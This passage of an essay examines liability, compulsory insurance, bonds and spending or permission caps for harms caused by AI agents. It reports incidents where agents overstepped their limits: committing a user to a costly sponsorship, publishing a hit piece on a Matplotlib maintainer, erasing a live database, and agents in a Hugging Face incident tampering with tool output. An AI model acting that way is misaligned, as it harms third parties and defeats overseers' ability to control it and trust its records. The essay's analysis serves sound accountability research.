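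The framework also doesn't produce percentages of fault, as Hilbert accepts. For the hardest cases he points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one polluter can have to pay the whole bill if nobody can divide the harm. In the earlier example of a $100,000 loss, where a penniless user was 70% at fault and a rich deployer 30%, the victim collected $30,000. Under a Superfund-like rule, the deployer would pay all $100,000. That seems harsh on the deployer, and much harsher on one that was only 5% at fault, but otherwise most of the loss stays with a victim who wasn't at fault at all.

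Another obstacle is that victims usually have much less evidence than the companies. Hilbert suggests presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show adequate care. He also warns that lawsuits can take years while the system keeps operating at enormous scale, a problem that dividing the blame well doesn't solve.

### When there is no organisation to sue

When people use AI for their own purposes, there is no employer to hold liable. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A developer might be liable when an agent exceeds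 its instructions this badly, but only if the claimant can prove a defect or carelessness. Otherwise the loss falls on the user or on whoever dealt with the agent.

Freely downloadable models make it harder to hold a developer liable. Thousands of people may copy and modify one, and some remove its safeguards. The original developer can't recall those copies or see how they are used. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity, which protects volunteers but leaves people harmed by users of the software with fewer people to sue. A company that builds a commercial product from such a model can still be liable, so this gap is largest when an individual runs the model at home.

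The 2026 incident at Matplotlib, a widely used open-source program for drawing charts, combined several of these problems. In February, a maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personalised "hit piece" about him after the project rejected its code. Yao says the agent ran in a setup like OpenClaw. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the piece before it appeared. If such an operator can't be found, a victim has no user to sue, and the model's developer may reply that it had no part in setting up the agent.

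Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compare the problem of accountability for AI to medieval English law on dogs. They classify AI systems by how dangerous the systems are and whether someone can answer for them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
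|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: a copied and modified open model that gives bad coding advice |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners are liable for harm caused by Pomeranians and pit bulls, and pit bulls are regulated more closely. Society mostly tolerates foxes. The researchers want regulation to keep wolves away from anything dangerous, because it may be impossible to sue anyone after a wolf causes harm.

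The comparison is useful because it separates how dangerous an agent is from whether it has an owner, which the phrase "rogue AI" tends to mix up. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI has admitted running those agents, so they were more like pit bulls that escaped their owner. The Matplotlib agent was closer to a fox, though the man it attacked may have seen it as more dangerous. Weinstock also suggests treating truly ownerless agents like corporations, so that a court could hold the agents themselves liable. That would compensate victims only if the agent had money that a court could seize.

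His more practical proposal is a digital "dog tag" that identifies an agent's owner and what it has permission to do. Senator Mark Warner proposed a similar idea in the AI AGENT Act, which he introduced on 21 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An earlier draft of the bill would have required providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, CyberScoop reported. Someone running a downloaded model could leave the tag off, so tags would work best if websites blocked agents without one. Even when a tag identifies the owner, an owner with $300,000 could pay only 3% of a $10 million loss.

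## Requiring insurance, bonds or capital before an AI system acts

The law can also require proof of funds in advance. Before the agent accessed any accounts, the sole trader would have to show that $10 million, or a smaller sum set by law, was available to compensate the 2,000 clients. With only $300,000 in assets, the trader would probably have to buy insurance. The alternatives are a bond, which is money the trader locks away for future claimants, and a capital requirement, under which the business must own a minimum amount of assets.

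Any of these can get victims paid. Making the trader more careful is harder, and depends mostly on what an insurer can see.

### How insurance can restore care

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed a rule under which people may take up a risky activity only if their insurance and their remaining assets together reach a required amount, z. Suppose the insurer can see how much care a customer takes and charges a fair premium, with nothing added for costs or profit. Cover of c then costs p(x)c. After an accident the customer also loses the assets they have left, which under the rule come to z − c. Adding the cost of care, x, their total expected cost is

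x + p(x)c + p(x)(z − c) = x + p(x)z

The customer's own wealth no longer affects how much reason they have to take care. Someone with $300,000 who must meet a $10 million requirement has as much reason as someone who owns $10 million.

Under strict liability, full insurance for the trader costs $200,000 a year. Testing on dummy accounts halves the 2% chance of an error, which cuts the premium to $100,000. The tests cost $50,000, so they are well worth running.

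| Required cover | Premium without testing | Premium with testing | Trader's total saving from testing | Does the trader test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, and the insurer sees the testing | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| $1 million, and the insurer sees the testing | $20,000 | $10,000 | About $13,000 | No |
| $10 million, but the price ignores the testing | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | No |

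With the $1 million policy, testing saves the trader $10,000 in premium and about $3,000 in expected losses of their own assets. Testing becomes worthwhile only when cover and assets together reach $5 million, the same threshold as for a trader relying on personal wealth. A law could therefore require cover for half the possible harm and still lead the trader to test, but clients would recover only half their losses.

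Full cover also makes the trader reconsider whether to run the business. Insurance and testing together cost $150,000 a year and the business earns $100,000, so the trader must either close or charge each client at least $25 more. If the clients won't pay that for a service that fully compensates them, closing is the right result, because the business was costing society more than it produced.

However, liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so under a negligence rule it pays nothing if the trader ran the tests. Requiring insurance solves the problem of a liable person who has no money, but it doesn't help when nobody is liable.

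### When the insurer cannot see the precaution

If full cover costs the same whether or not the trader tests, the trader gains nothing by testing. The insurer will therefore expect no testing and charge $200,000. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for people's tendency to take less care when someone else will pay.

A common remedy is to leave part of the loss with the customer. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. A customer with full cover at a fixed price won't take it. With $60,000 of cover, the customer bears the other $40,000 and takes the precaution because it saves them $1,200 on average. This can't work for the sole trader, who would have to bear $5 million of the loss before the tests were worth their price, but has only $300,000 to lose.

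It also doesn't help much if the insurer investigates after an error and refuses to pay when the trader skipped the tests. Shavell finds that such a clause can work as well as a discount, but he assumes that customers can pay for the harm themselves. A trader who loses the insurance loses at most $300,000. With a 2% chance of an error, the trader's expected loss from a refusal is at most $6,000 a year, and the refusal would leave the clients with almost no compensation. Some motor insurance laws protect victims by making the insurer pay first and then recover the money from, say, a drunk driver. The victim is then compensated, but the driver still can't lose more than they own.

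Even paying the premium can reduce care, because it leaves people with less to lose. In one of Shavell's examples, converted to dollars, someone with $50,000 can spend $2,490 to cut the chance of a $100,000 loss from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, the precaution saves them $2,500 on average, so they take it. If they must first pay a $1,000 premium, they have only $49,000 left to lose, so the precaution saves them $2,450 on average and they skip it.

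According to Shavell, compulsory insurance is better than a pure asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care the insured takes. If they can't, either may be better, and it may even make sense to forbid liability insurance.

AI agents could be easier for insurers to observe than drivers. An insurer can't watch every driver, but it could ask for the records of the trader's tests and check them before setting a price. This would work only if the records were accurate and complete.

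### Insurance, bonds and capital compared

| | Who pays after an error | Who checks the precautions | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurer, from many customers' premiums | The insurer, if it can see them | People who can't afford the premium or find an insurer |
| Bond | The trader, from money already locked away | Normally only the trader, though someone must judge claims | People who can't lock away the full amount |
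| Capital requirement | The trader, from the business's assets | Normally only the trader, while a regulator checks the assets | People who own too little |

A bond protects victims better than a capital requirement of the same size, because a business can spend or lose its capital before anyone makes a claim. Both avoid moral hazard by keeping the business's own money at stake. But neither makes a business with few assets behave like one with many. A capital requirement works by keeping out the businesses with the least to lose, which would also be the least careful.

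Compulsory insurance keeps out fewer people than a minimum asset requirement. Shavell imagines an activity with a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. Two-thirds of potential participants would gain $5,000 each, and the rest would gain $15,000 each. Since the expected harm is $10,000, only the second group should take part. Requiring everyone to own $50,000 deters the first group, but it also bars anyone in the second group who owns less. Requiring full insurance, which costs $10,000, also deters the first group but admits anyone in the second who can afford the premium.

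That example leaves out care. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) studies people whose care affects the size of the harm but not its probability. It finds that banning judgment-proof people from the activity can be best. This could matter for AI because many precautions, such as a cap on the number of accounts an agent can change, mainly limit the size of an accident.

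The case for any requirement is strongest when the people harmed would be strangers to the firm. Shavell argues that requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, because informed customers will pay more for a safer service. The trader's clients may not be informed enough for this to work.

### The motor insurance precedent

In 1927 Massachusetts became the first American state to make motor liability insurance compulsory, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. This history comes from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Insurers also founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

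Cars suit compulsory insurance unusually well. A number plate connects each car to an owner, and insurers have records of past accidents, so they can charge bad drivers more. Most crashes are separate events, so premiums from the many drivers who don't crash can cover the few who do. AI agents don't yet have an equivalent of number plates, and one faulty model can cause thousands of errors at once.

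The precedent is also limited on compensation, because compulsory motor insurance pays for ordinary accidents but leaves much of the loss from the worst ones uncovered. States require drivers to carry some cover, but none requires anything close to the $86.43 million that the jury assigned to George McGee, the driver in the Tesla case.

### The insurance market in 2026

Requiring people to buy insurance achieves little if nobody will sell it. On 23 April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for such exclusions in 2026. Some of the wording is very broad. For example, the insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose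 its cover merely because a claimant mentioned AI.

Insurers don't always use the exclusions they have had approved. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its own. Insurers wrote most existing business policies before generative AI became common, and the industry generally agrees that those policies still cover it. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from this "silent" cover, which nobody has priced. Much of the withdrawal from AI cover may therefore be still to come. If a law made AI cover compulsory after insurers had withdrawn, it would in effect ban the systems it applied to, because nobody could buy the cover.

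By contrast, a few specialist insurers cover AI failures. Munich Re agrees a target accuracy with the customer and pays if the AI system falls below it. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for problems such as inaccurate output, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AIUC also requires customers to pass an outside evaluation every quarter, so it can observe at least some of their precautions.

Those limits are large enough to cover the trader's $10 million exposure, but the trader may still struggle to buy a policy. These insurers find it easier to cover companies that control their own models, and one AXA XL product excludes businesses that use other companies' services, such as ChatGPT. The limits are too low for the largest developers. OpenAI has reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single copyright settlement.

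The caution has technical reasons. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. AI failed three, had significant problems with five and passed one. CSIS names *maximum possible loss* and *information asymmetry* as two of the failures, but gives the third as *loss frequency* in its summary and *average loss amount* in its main discussion. All four criteria matter for pricing insurance.

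Maximum possible loss is the most an insurer might have to pay after one event. An insurer needs to know this figure to be sure of staying solvent. A defect in a single widely used AI model could lead to claims from thousands of otherwise unrelated customers.

The average loss is the cost of a typical claim. CSIS notes that false statements by AI systems cost Air Canada C$812 and have led to claims of $110 million against Google. The amounts it cites range from Air Canada's loss to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. If the chance of a claim were 2%, the fair premium would be about C$16 for a loss like Air Canada's and $30 million for one like Anthropic's.

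Insurers have little history from which to estimate loss frequency, which is how often claims occur. A Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that their answers about AI mostly reflected opinions because they had so little data. An insurer that can't tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk has no basis for offering the sole trader a $100,000 discount, so the trader could lose the incentive to test.

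Customers know much more than the insurer about which models they use and how carefully they check them. This information asymmetry causes moral hazard and *adverse selection*, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. If everyone pays the same price, safer customers get poor value and leave, which raises the average risk and then the price.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI are exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. That seems plausible for ordinary losses. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and if AI insurance takes as long, the market won't be ready for a law that requires cover next year.

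### A deposit that pays when an agent breaks a promise

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking the company that runs an agent to put down its own money, which avoids the problem of pricing. The paper calls this insurance, but it is closer to a bond.

1. The company makes a promise that a computer can check, such as "this agent will email only people on this list." It sets a payment for each proven violation and deposits a reserve with a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the company can't secretly edit.
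2. While the agent works, software records its actions and any permission the user gives. After each record it sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the log, and it regularly saves fingerprints to the blockchain. Later changes to the log would no longer match.
3. A user who finds a violation files a claim and puts down a small deposit to discourage baseless ones.
4. The company has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which checks it against the fingerprints and then tests whether the agent broke the rule.
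5. If it did, the user receives the payment and gets the deposit back. If it didn't, the company keeps the deposit. A company that can't produce a matching log loses automatically.

The last rule gives companies a reason to keep the good records that victims of AI errors often lack. Fingerprints matter because the agent itself may tamper with the evidence. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

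Hua and colleagues built the system and put 16 trial claims through it on a live blockchain. They also tested its rules on AI agents doing benchmark tasks. The rules detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any. They caught over 90% of successful attempts to trick an agent into doing something harmful, such as sending money to an attacker, but fewer than 20% of the runs in which customer-service agents broke their policies. Much of the evidence was in ordinary conversation, which the rules couldn't read. When the researchers had agents record permissions and similar facts in a fixed format, overall detection rose to 79.8%.

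When violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct reports. The improved version wrongly reported a violation in 7.4% of the runs without one. If 1% of 10,000 runs contained a violation, the system would correctly flag about 80 runs and wrongly flag about 730. If users claimed every time, a company could pay for about nine false alarms for each real violation flagged. Real promises might be less ambiguous than those in the tests, but payments would have to stay small until the false alarm rate fell.

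The tests did not cover how large the payments and reserves should be. In the researchers' example, a company deposits one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, and pays a tenth of an ether for each violation. If one fault affected 2,000 users, the deposit would cover the first ten, and the rest would wait for the company to add more. The payment is also fixed in advance, so it may be much more or less than the user lost. Only people registered for the session can claim, so in the Australian gym case, the man could have collected a payment for the cancellation that moved him up the queue, while the person he displaced would have received nothing.

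### Pricing cover from an agent's records

Another proposal is meant to give insurers the information they lack. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue that insurers can't sensibly price a model, because the same model might be harmless in one job and ruinous in another. They propose that insurers price each customer's use of an agent for a particular type of task, based on the log of what the agent did.

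First, the customer limits the agent to a defined role with fixed permissions, so that one log is comparable with the next. A program then sorts each logged action into a type, such as reading, deleting or moving money, and scores its risk. The score depends on how far the damage could spend itself across other systems and, above all, on whether anyone could undo the action. Reading a file scores zero because it changes nothing. Finally, the program combines the scores with the customer's circumstances and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim:

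expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a claim, v is how clearly the log connects the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer agrees to bear. S is the size of the loss, D is the part the customer pays first, and C is the policy's limit. E is the average over possible losses. To get the premium, the insurer adds a charge for very large losses. It can also require a human review whenever the expected saving exceeds the review's cost.

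In a simulation with four types of customer, this method's average pricing error was $569, compared with $17,700 for charging everyone the same. Part of that improvement comes from the simulation's design, which generated losses using the same kind of rules that set the prices. The score alone predicted danger only modestly well. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, it identified the riskier of two runs about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

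Reviews had a clearer effect than premiums. On 1,000 of the real logs, targeted controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, while changing the premium didn't reduce these losses. This doesn't contradict Shavell, because the agents had already acted and nobody could respond to a higher premium by taking more care. The researchers had no insurance claims to use, so they estimated the dollar amounts from public incidents.

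Xu and colleagues say their method shouldn't be used for agents without a defined role. It would suit the sole trader, whose agent does one job on similar accounts, but would be much less useful for an agent that books gym classes one day and negotiates with conference organisers the next.

### Companies that hold an agent's money

The most ambitious proposal, in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), would give AI agents their own companies, called "algorithmic corporations" or A-corps. A human would own each A-corp, and AI systems would run it.

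The owner would register the A-corp publicly and disclose who owns it. The A-corp could then hold money and sign contracts, and victims could sue it. Its managing AI would receive a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, for example to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent could check its permission against the register in a fraction of a second. Every action under a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's own, so it couldn't argue that an agent had strayed from its assigned work (a "frolic" in legal terms). In time, the law would require agents to use A-corps for significant public actions and businesses to check the agents' credentials.

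This would make it much easier to find out whom to sue, but not necessarily to collect damages. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owner normally risks only the money in the A-corp. Suppose the trader puts $10,000 into one and keeps the other $290,000. After a $10 million error, the clients could collect 0.1% of their losses instead of 3%. The proposal relies on courts to hold the owners of underfunded A-corps liable, as they sometimes do with ordinary companies. Even then, the clients could collect only another $290,000 from the trader. A-corps would do far more for victims if each had to carry enough insurance or capital to cover the harm its agents could cause.

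Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to influence the AI systems directly. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so an AI that could lose them in a lawsuit would have a reason to obey the law. But Shavell's argument would then apply to the AI manager too, because one with $10,000 to lose has little reason to prevent a $10 million loss. Another danger is that A-corps could help badly behaved AI systems accumulate money. Arbel and colleagues reply that such systems would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and seize what an A-corp owns.

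Nobody has tested any of this. The digital keys are ordinary technology, and Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that software helps to govern. It is much less certain whether AI managers would respond to the threat of losing money.

### Less care, higher prices and private rules

The oldest objection is that insurance makes people careless. Shavell quotes the legal scholar André Tunc, who says liability insurance would have seemed immoral in the early nineteenth century. The Soviet Union banned it, yet insurers now make more than 90% of liability payments in the United States, without obvious harm to the legal system.

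The objection is weaker than it seems for people with little money, because they had little reason to take care even without insurance. Full cover at a flat price removes even that small incentive, so the trader might drop an easy precaution such as a daily cap on account changes. That is a loss, but the clients get full compensation and the trader has to pay for the risk. The insurer could also make easy precautions a condition of cover, if it can check them before the agent starts.

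Small users have a better complaint, because someone who gets a lot of value from an agent may not have the cash for a premium. Shavell shows that, for this reason, the best requirement may be less than full cover. The reason for a high premium also matters. If the trader's true risk is 1% and the insurer charges $100,000, the price reflects the expected harm. If the insurer guesses 4% because it has no data, it charges $400,000 and may close a useful business. Better incident records would help, and so would exempting people who could pay for any harm they might cause, such as the trader with only 60 accounts.

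The third worry is that compulsory cover would let private insurers decide what people may do with AI. Insurers have played this role before. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts many American fire-safety codes. The public has some say over those codes because they become law only when a state or local government adopts them, but no government has to approve an insurer's refusal to cover an AI agent.

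Insurers may also regulate too little. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on security, and seldom checked their customers closely. CSIS proposes licensed independent organisations to do the checking, and Connecticut will license up to five in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that a public licence and conflict-of-interest rules would prevent this. They should help, though a checker that needs repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the study.)

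An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit. If the trader has a $1 million policy, the insurer pays $1 million whether the error affects 200 accounts or all 2,000. The insurer benefits financially from making the error less likely, but not from keeping it to 200 accounts.

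## Limiting how much one person can set in motion

Insurance can pay for the sole trader's errors, and capping how many accounts the agent can change can keep those errors small. Suppose the software that holds the accounts won't let the agent change more than 40 of them until the trader has checked the results. At $5,000 per account, an error then costs at most $200,000 before the first check, which the trader can pay in full from their $300,000.

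If the check always works, the average harm falls from $200,000 a year to $4,000, which is also the fair premium for full insurance cover. A business that used to cost society more than it produced is then worth running if the checks cost less than about $96,000 a year.

### What a cap is worth to the trader

Checks take time, however, and sometimes miss errors. Suppose the trader changes the agent's instructions once a month, and a faulty change would affect every account. Checking 40 accounts takes 15 minutes of the trader's time, worth $25, and catches the error 90% of the time. The trader could check once, after the first 40 accounts, and then let the agent change the rest. Programmers call this a *staged release*. The trader could instead check after every 40 accounts, which means 50 checks a month.

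| Arrangement | Cost of checks per year | Average harm per year | Trader's own average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| One check after the first 40 accounts | $300 | $23,600 | $4,200 |
| A check after every 40 accounts | $15,000 | About $4,400 | $4,200 |

Even a purely self-interested trader would do the single check, which costs $300 and saves them $1,800. Adding the other 49 checks each month costs $14,700 a year and prevents about $19,200 of harm, so society should want them. But they are worth nothing to the trader, because if the first check misses the error, the second batch of accounts takes the loss to $400,000, and the trader has already lost everything. Somebody else, such as a regulator, an insurer or the company that holds the accounts, therefore has to impose the stricter cap.

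The figures in the table depend on each check having an independent chance of catching the error. If the trader looks only at the size of each trade, and the error is in how the agent records tax, all 50 checks will miss it and the clients could still lose $10 million. A staged release can also miss errors that take time to appear. A tax error might show up only at the end of the year, long after the agent had changed every account.

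### Permissions, spending limits and ways back

Narrow permissions rule out some actions altogether. The trader's agent might be allowed to read client files and place trades but not to withdraw money. The gym's booking software had no such limit on cancellations.

Limits on an agent's permissions can't rule out actions its job requires, such as trades by a trading agent. People also grant broad permissions because narrow ones take time to set up and keep interrupting the work. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, lost a live website while updating a site with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A setup mistake on his new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Claude Code has settings that require approval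 for certain actions, but Grigorev had let it make and carry out the changes from start to finish, which he later said had removed the safety checks.

A limit on the amount per action should be paired with a limit on the total for a day or a week, counted across all of a person's agents. A limit of $5,000 per payment does little if an agent can make 2,000 payments. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for routine coding tasks, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. A cap on the total, set close to the expected cost, would have stopped this much sooner.

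The remaining protection is a way to stop the agent and undo what it has done. Grigorev recovered his data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, so his mistake did far less damage than it might have. Restoring from a backup works for a database but not for a sent email. A delay can make some actions reversible, for example if a bank holds large transfers for a day before completing them. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time and knows what to switch off.

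### Barings and Knight Capital

Banks and brokers learned about these controls from very expensive failures. In February 1995 Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost £827 million, more than the bank's capital. Leeson went to prison, but his imprisonment did not recover the money. He had run both the trading desk and the office that settled and recorded its trades, so he could hide his losses in an error account. Internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that the bank separate the two jobs, but it had not.

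Barings lacked a form of *two-person approval*, a rule that an action cannot proceed until a second person agrees to it. A separate settlement manager would have had to confirm Leeson's trades and would have seen that the losses were real. The manager would also have needed enough independence to report a star trader.

Knight Capital, an American broker, accidentally lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading code to only seven of eight servers. An old function on the eighth kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customer orders had already been filled. Knight's system made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

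Nearly every safeguard in this section was missing or failed. Knight's procedures did not require a second technician to review the installation. Knight had set a $2 million limit on one internal account but had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to stop the losses, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

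The SEC had already adopted its market access rule in 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that:

1. block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
2. reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones
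3. remain under the broker's own direct control, with narrow exceptions.

The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

This rule was in force when Knight failed, so requiring limits doesn't guarantee that they work. Knight had checks earlier in its system, but not at the last point before orders left for the market, where the fault was. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

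Still, the rule sensibly places the limit with the broker, whose customers can't switch off its controls to save time. The sole trader could be limited in the same way if the company holding the 2,000 accounts had to enforce the cap. A person who runs an agent on their own computer may not have to go through any such company, but they will usually need a bank, an email provider or a website that could set its own limits.

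### Amazon's outages

In a more recent example, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. The newspaper said engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* adds that reports blamed the tool for two outages, after engineers allowed it to "delete and recreate the environment".

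Amazon rejected this account. It said that the only event affected a single cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed a user's misconfigured access controls, which it said could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. Even so, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

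More serious failures followed in Amazon's online shop. On 2 March 2026 customers began seeing incorrect delivery times, and on 5 March a six-hour outage kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices and their account details. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the shop had four high-severity incidents in one week. Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported about 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. A "single authorized operator" could reportedly make a far-reaching change without any automated check, according to one document.

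Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shop, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the shop's most important parts. NDTV, summarising the Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. Treadwell also promised longer-term safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents.

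AI's role in the outages is disputed. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, an internal document written for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The deletion looks suspicious, but it may have corrected a mistake in the draft. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its early claims.

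Amazon also denied a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The denial is compatible with the 90-day rule, which reportedly applied to any change to the 335 systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

Limiting how much one person can set in motion seems the better design. An engineer who trusts an old wiki page can break a checkout page without using AI, and a reviewer often can't tell where an idea came from. Amazon admitted that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". On this account, the more serious fault was that one person's mistake could reach so far, so naming the engineer would have done little. Without figures from before and after the 90-day rule, we can't tell whether it reduced outages.

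### Five papers per author

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has limited how much each person can submit. AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. For the 2027 conference, STOC requires all authors to be human, to give their names and to take full responsibility for their papers. The 99-member programme committee evidently doubted that this was enough, because it added some structural safeguards:

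- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, unless the committee chair grants an exception.
- Every submission is public.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

STOC's author video makes an author do some of the work of showing that a paper deserves attention. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A paper without a video by 16 November 2026 counted as withdrawn. The video tests whether the presenter understands the paper, not whether the paper is correct. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand very little. The presenter can use AI to prepare the talk, but not to deliver it.

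STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. In early November 2026, just after the paper deadline, it listed 1,665, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. The committee had also warned that there could be many more without limits. If each paper needed three reviews and committee members wrote them all, each member would have to write about 50.

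The new rules didn't keep submissions near their old level, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them, so the count doesn't show that the rules failed. Two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a year, while submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, tripled to 60,000. The STOC figure also predates the video deadline, so some of the 1,665 papers may have dropped out since. It doesn't measure how many papers AI wrote or whether they are any good.

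A limit per author is also a weak way to control the total number of submissions. If researchers who used to submit one paper now submit two, the total doubles without anyone getting near the limit of five. The limit mainly stops a few people from submitting dozens, which could matter much more as AI gets better at research.

### Second reviewers who only click "approve"

A common objection to two-person approval is that the second person won't really check. Hospitals provide good evidence for this. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. When the rules required a second nurse to check a dose, one usually did, but hardly ever independently, because the second nurse typically already knew what the first had concluded. These checks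 made little difference to the number or severity of errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked without being required to, perhaps because they did so when in doubt.

Software reviewers have similar problems. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". PC Gamer pointed out that Amazon wanted more human oversight after laying off more than 30,000 people. AI-written code may also need more careful review. CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code.

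The way employers measure work can also discourage reviewers from rejecting changes. A reviewer who rejects a change delays a colleague and approves less code that day. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), Amazon's senior engineers say it is best to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, and call measures such as the amount of AI use or the number of code changes deeply flawed. They also say that these measures currently correlate well with the results that matter, so managers may be reluctant to give them up.

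A second reviewer needs time and authority, and needs to form a view before seeing the first person's. An employer can test whether approval works by occasionally submitting a change with a planted error. If reviewers approve most of these changes, requiring a second approval just adds delay.

### When everyone is responsible

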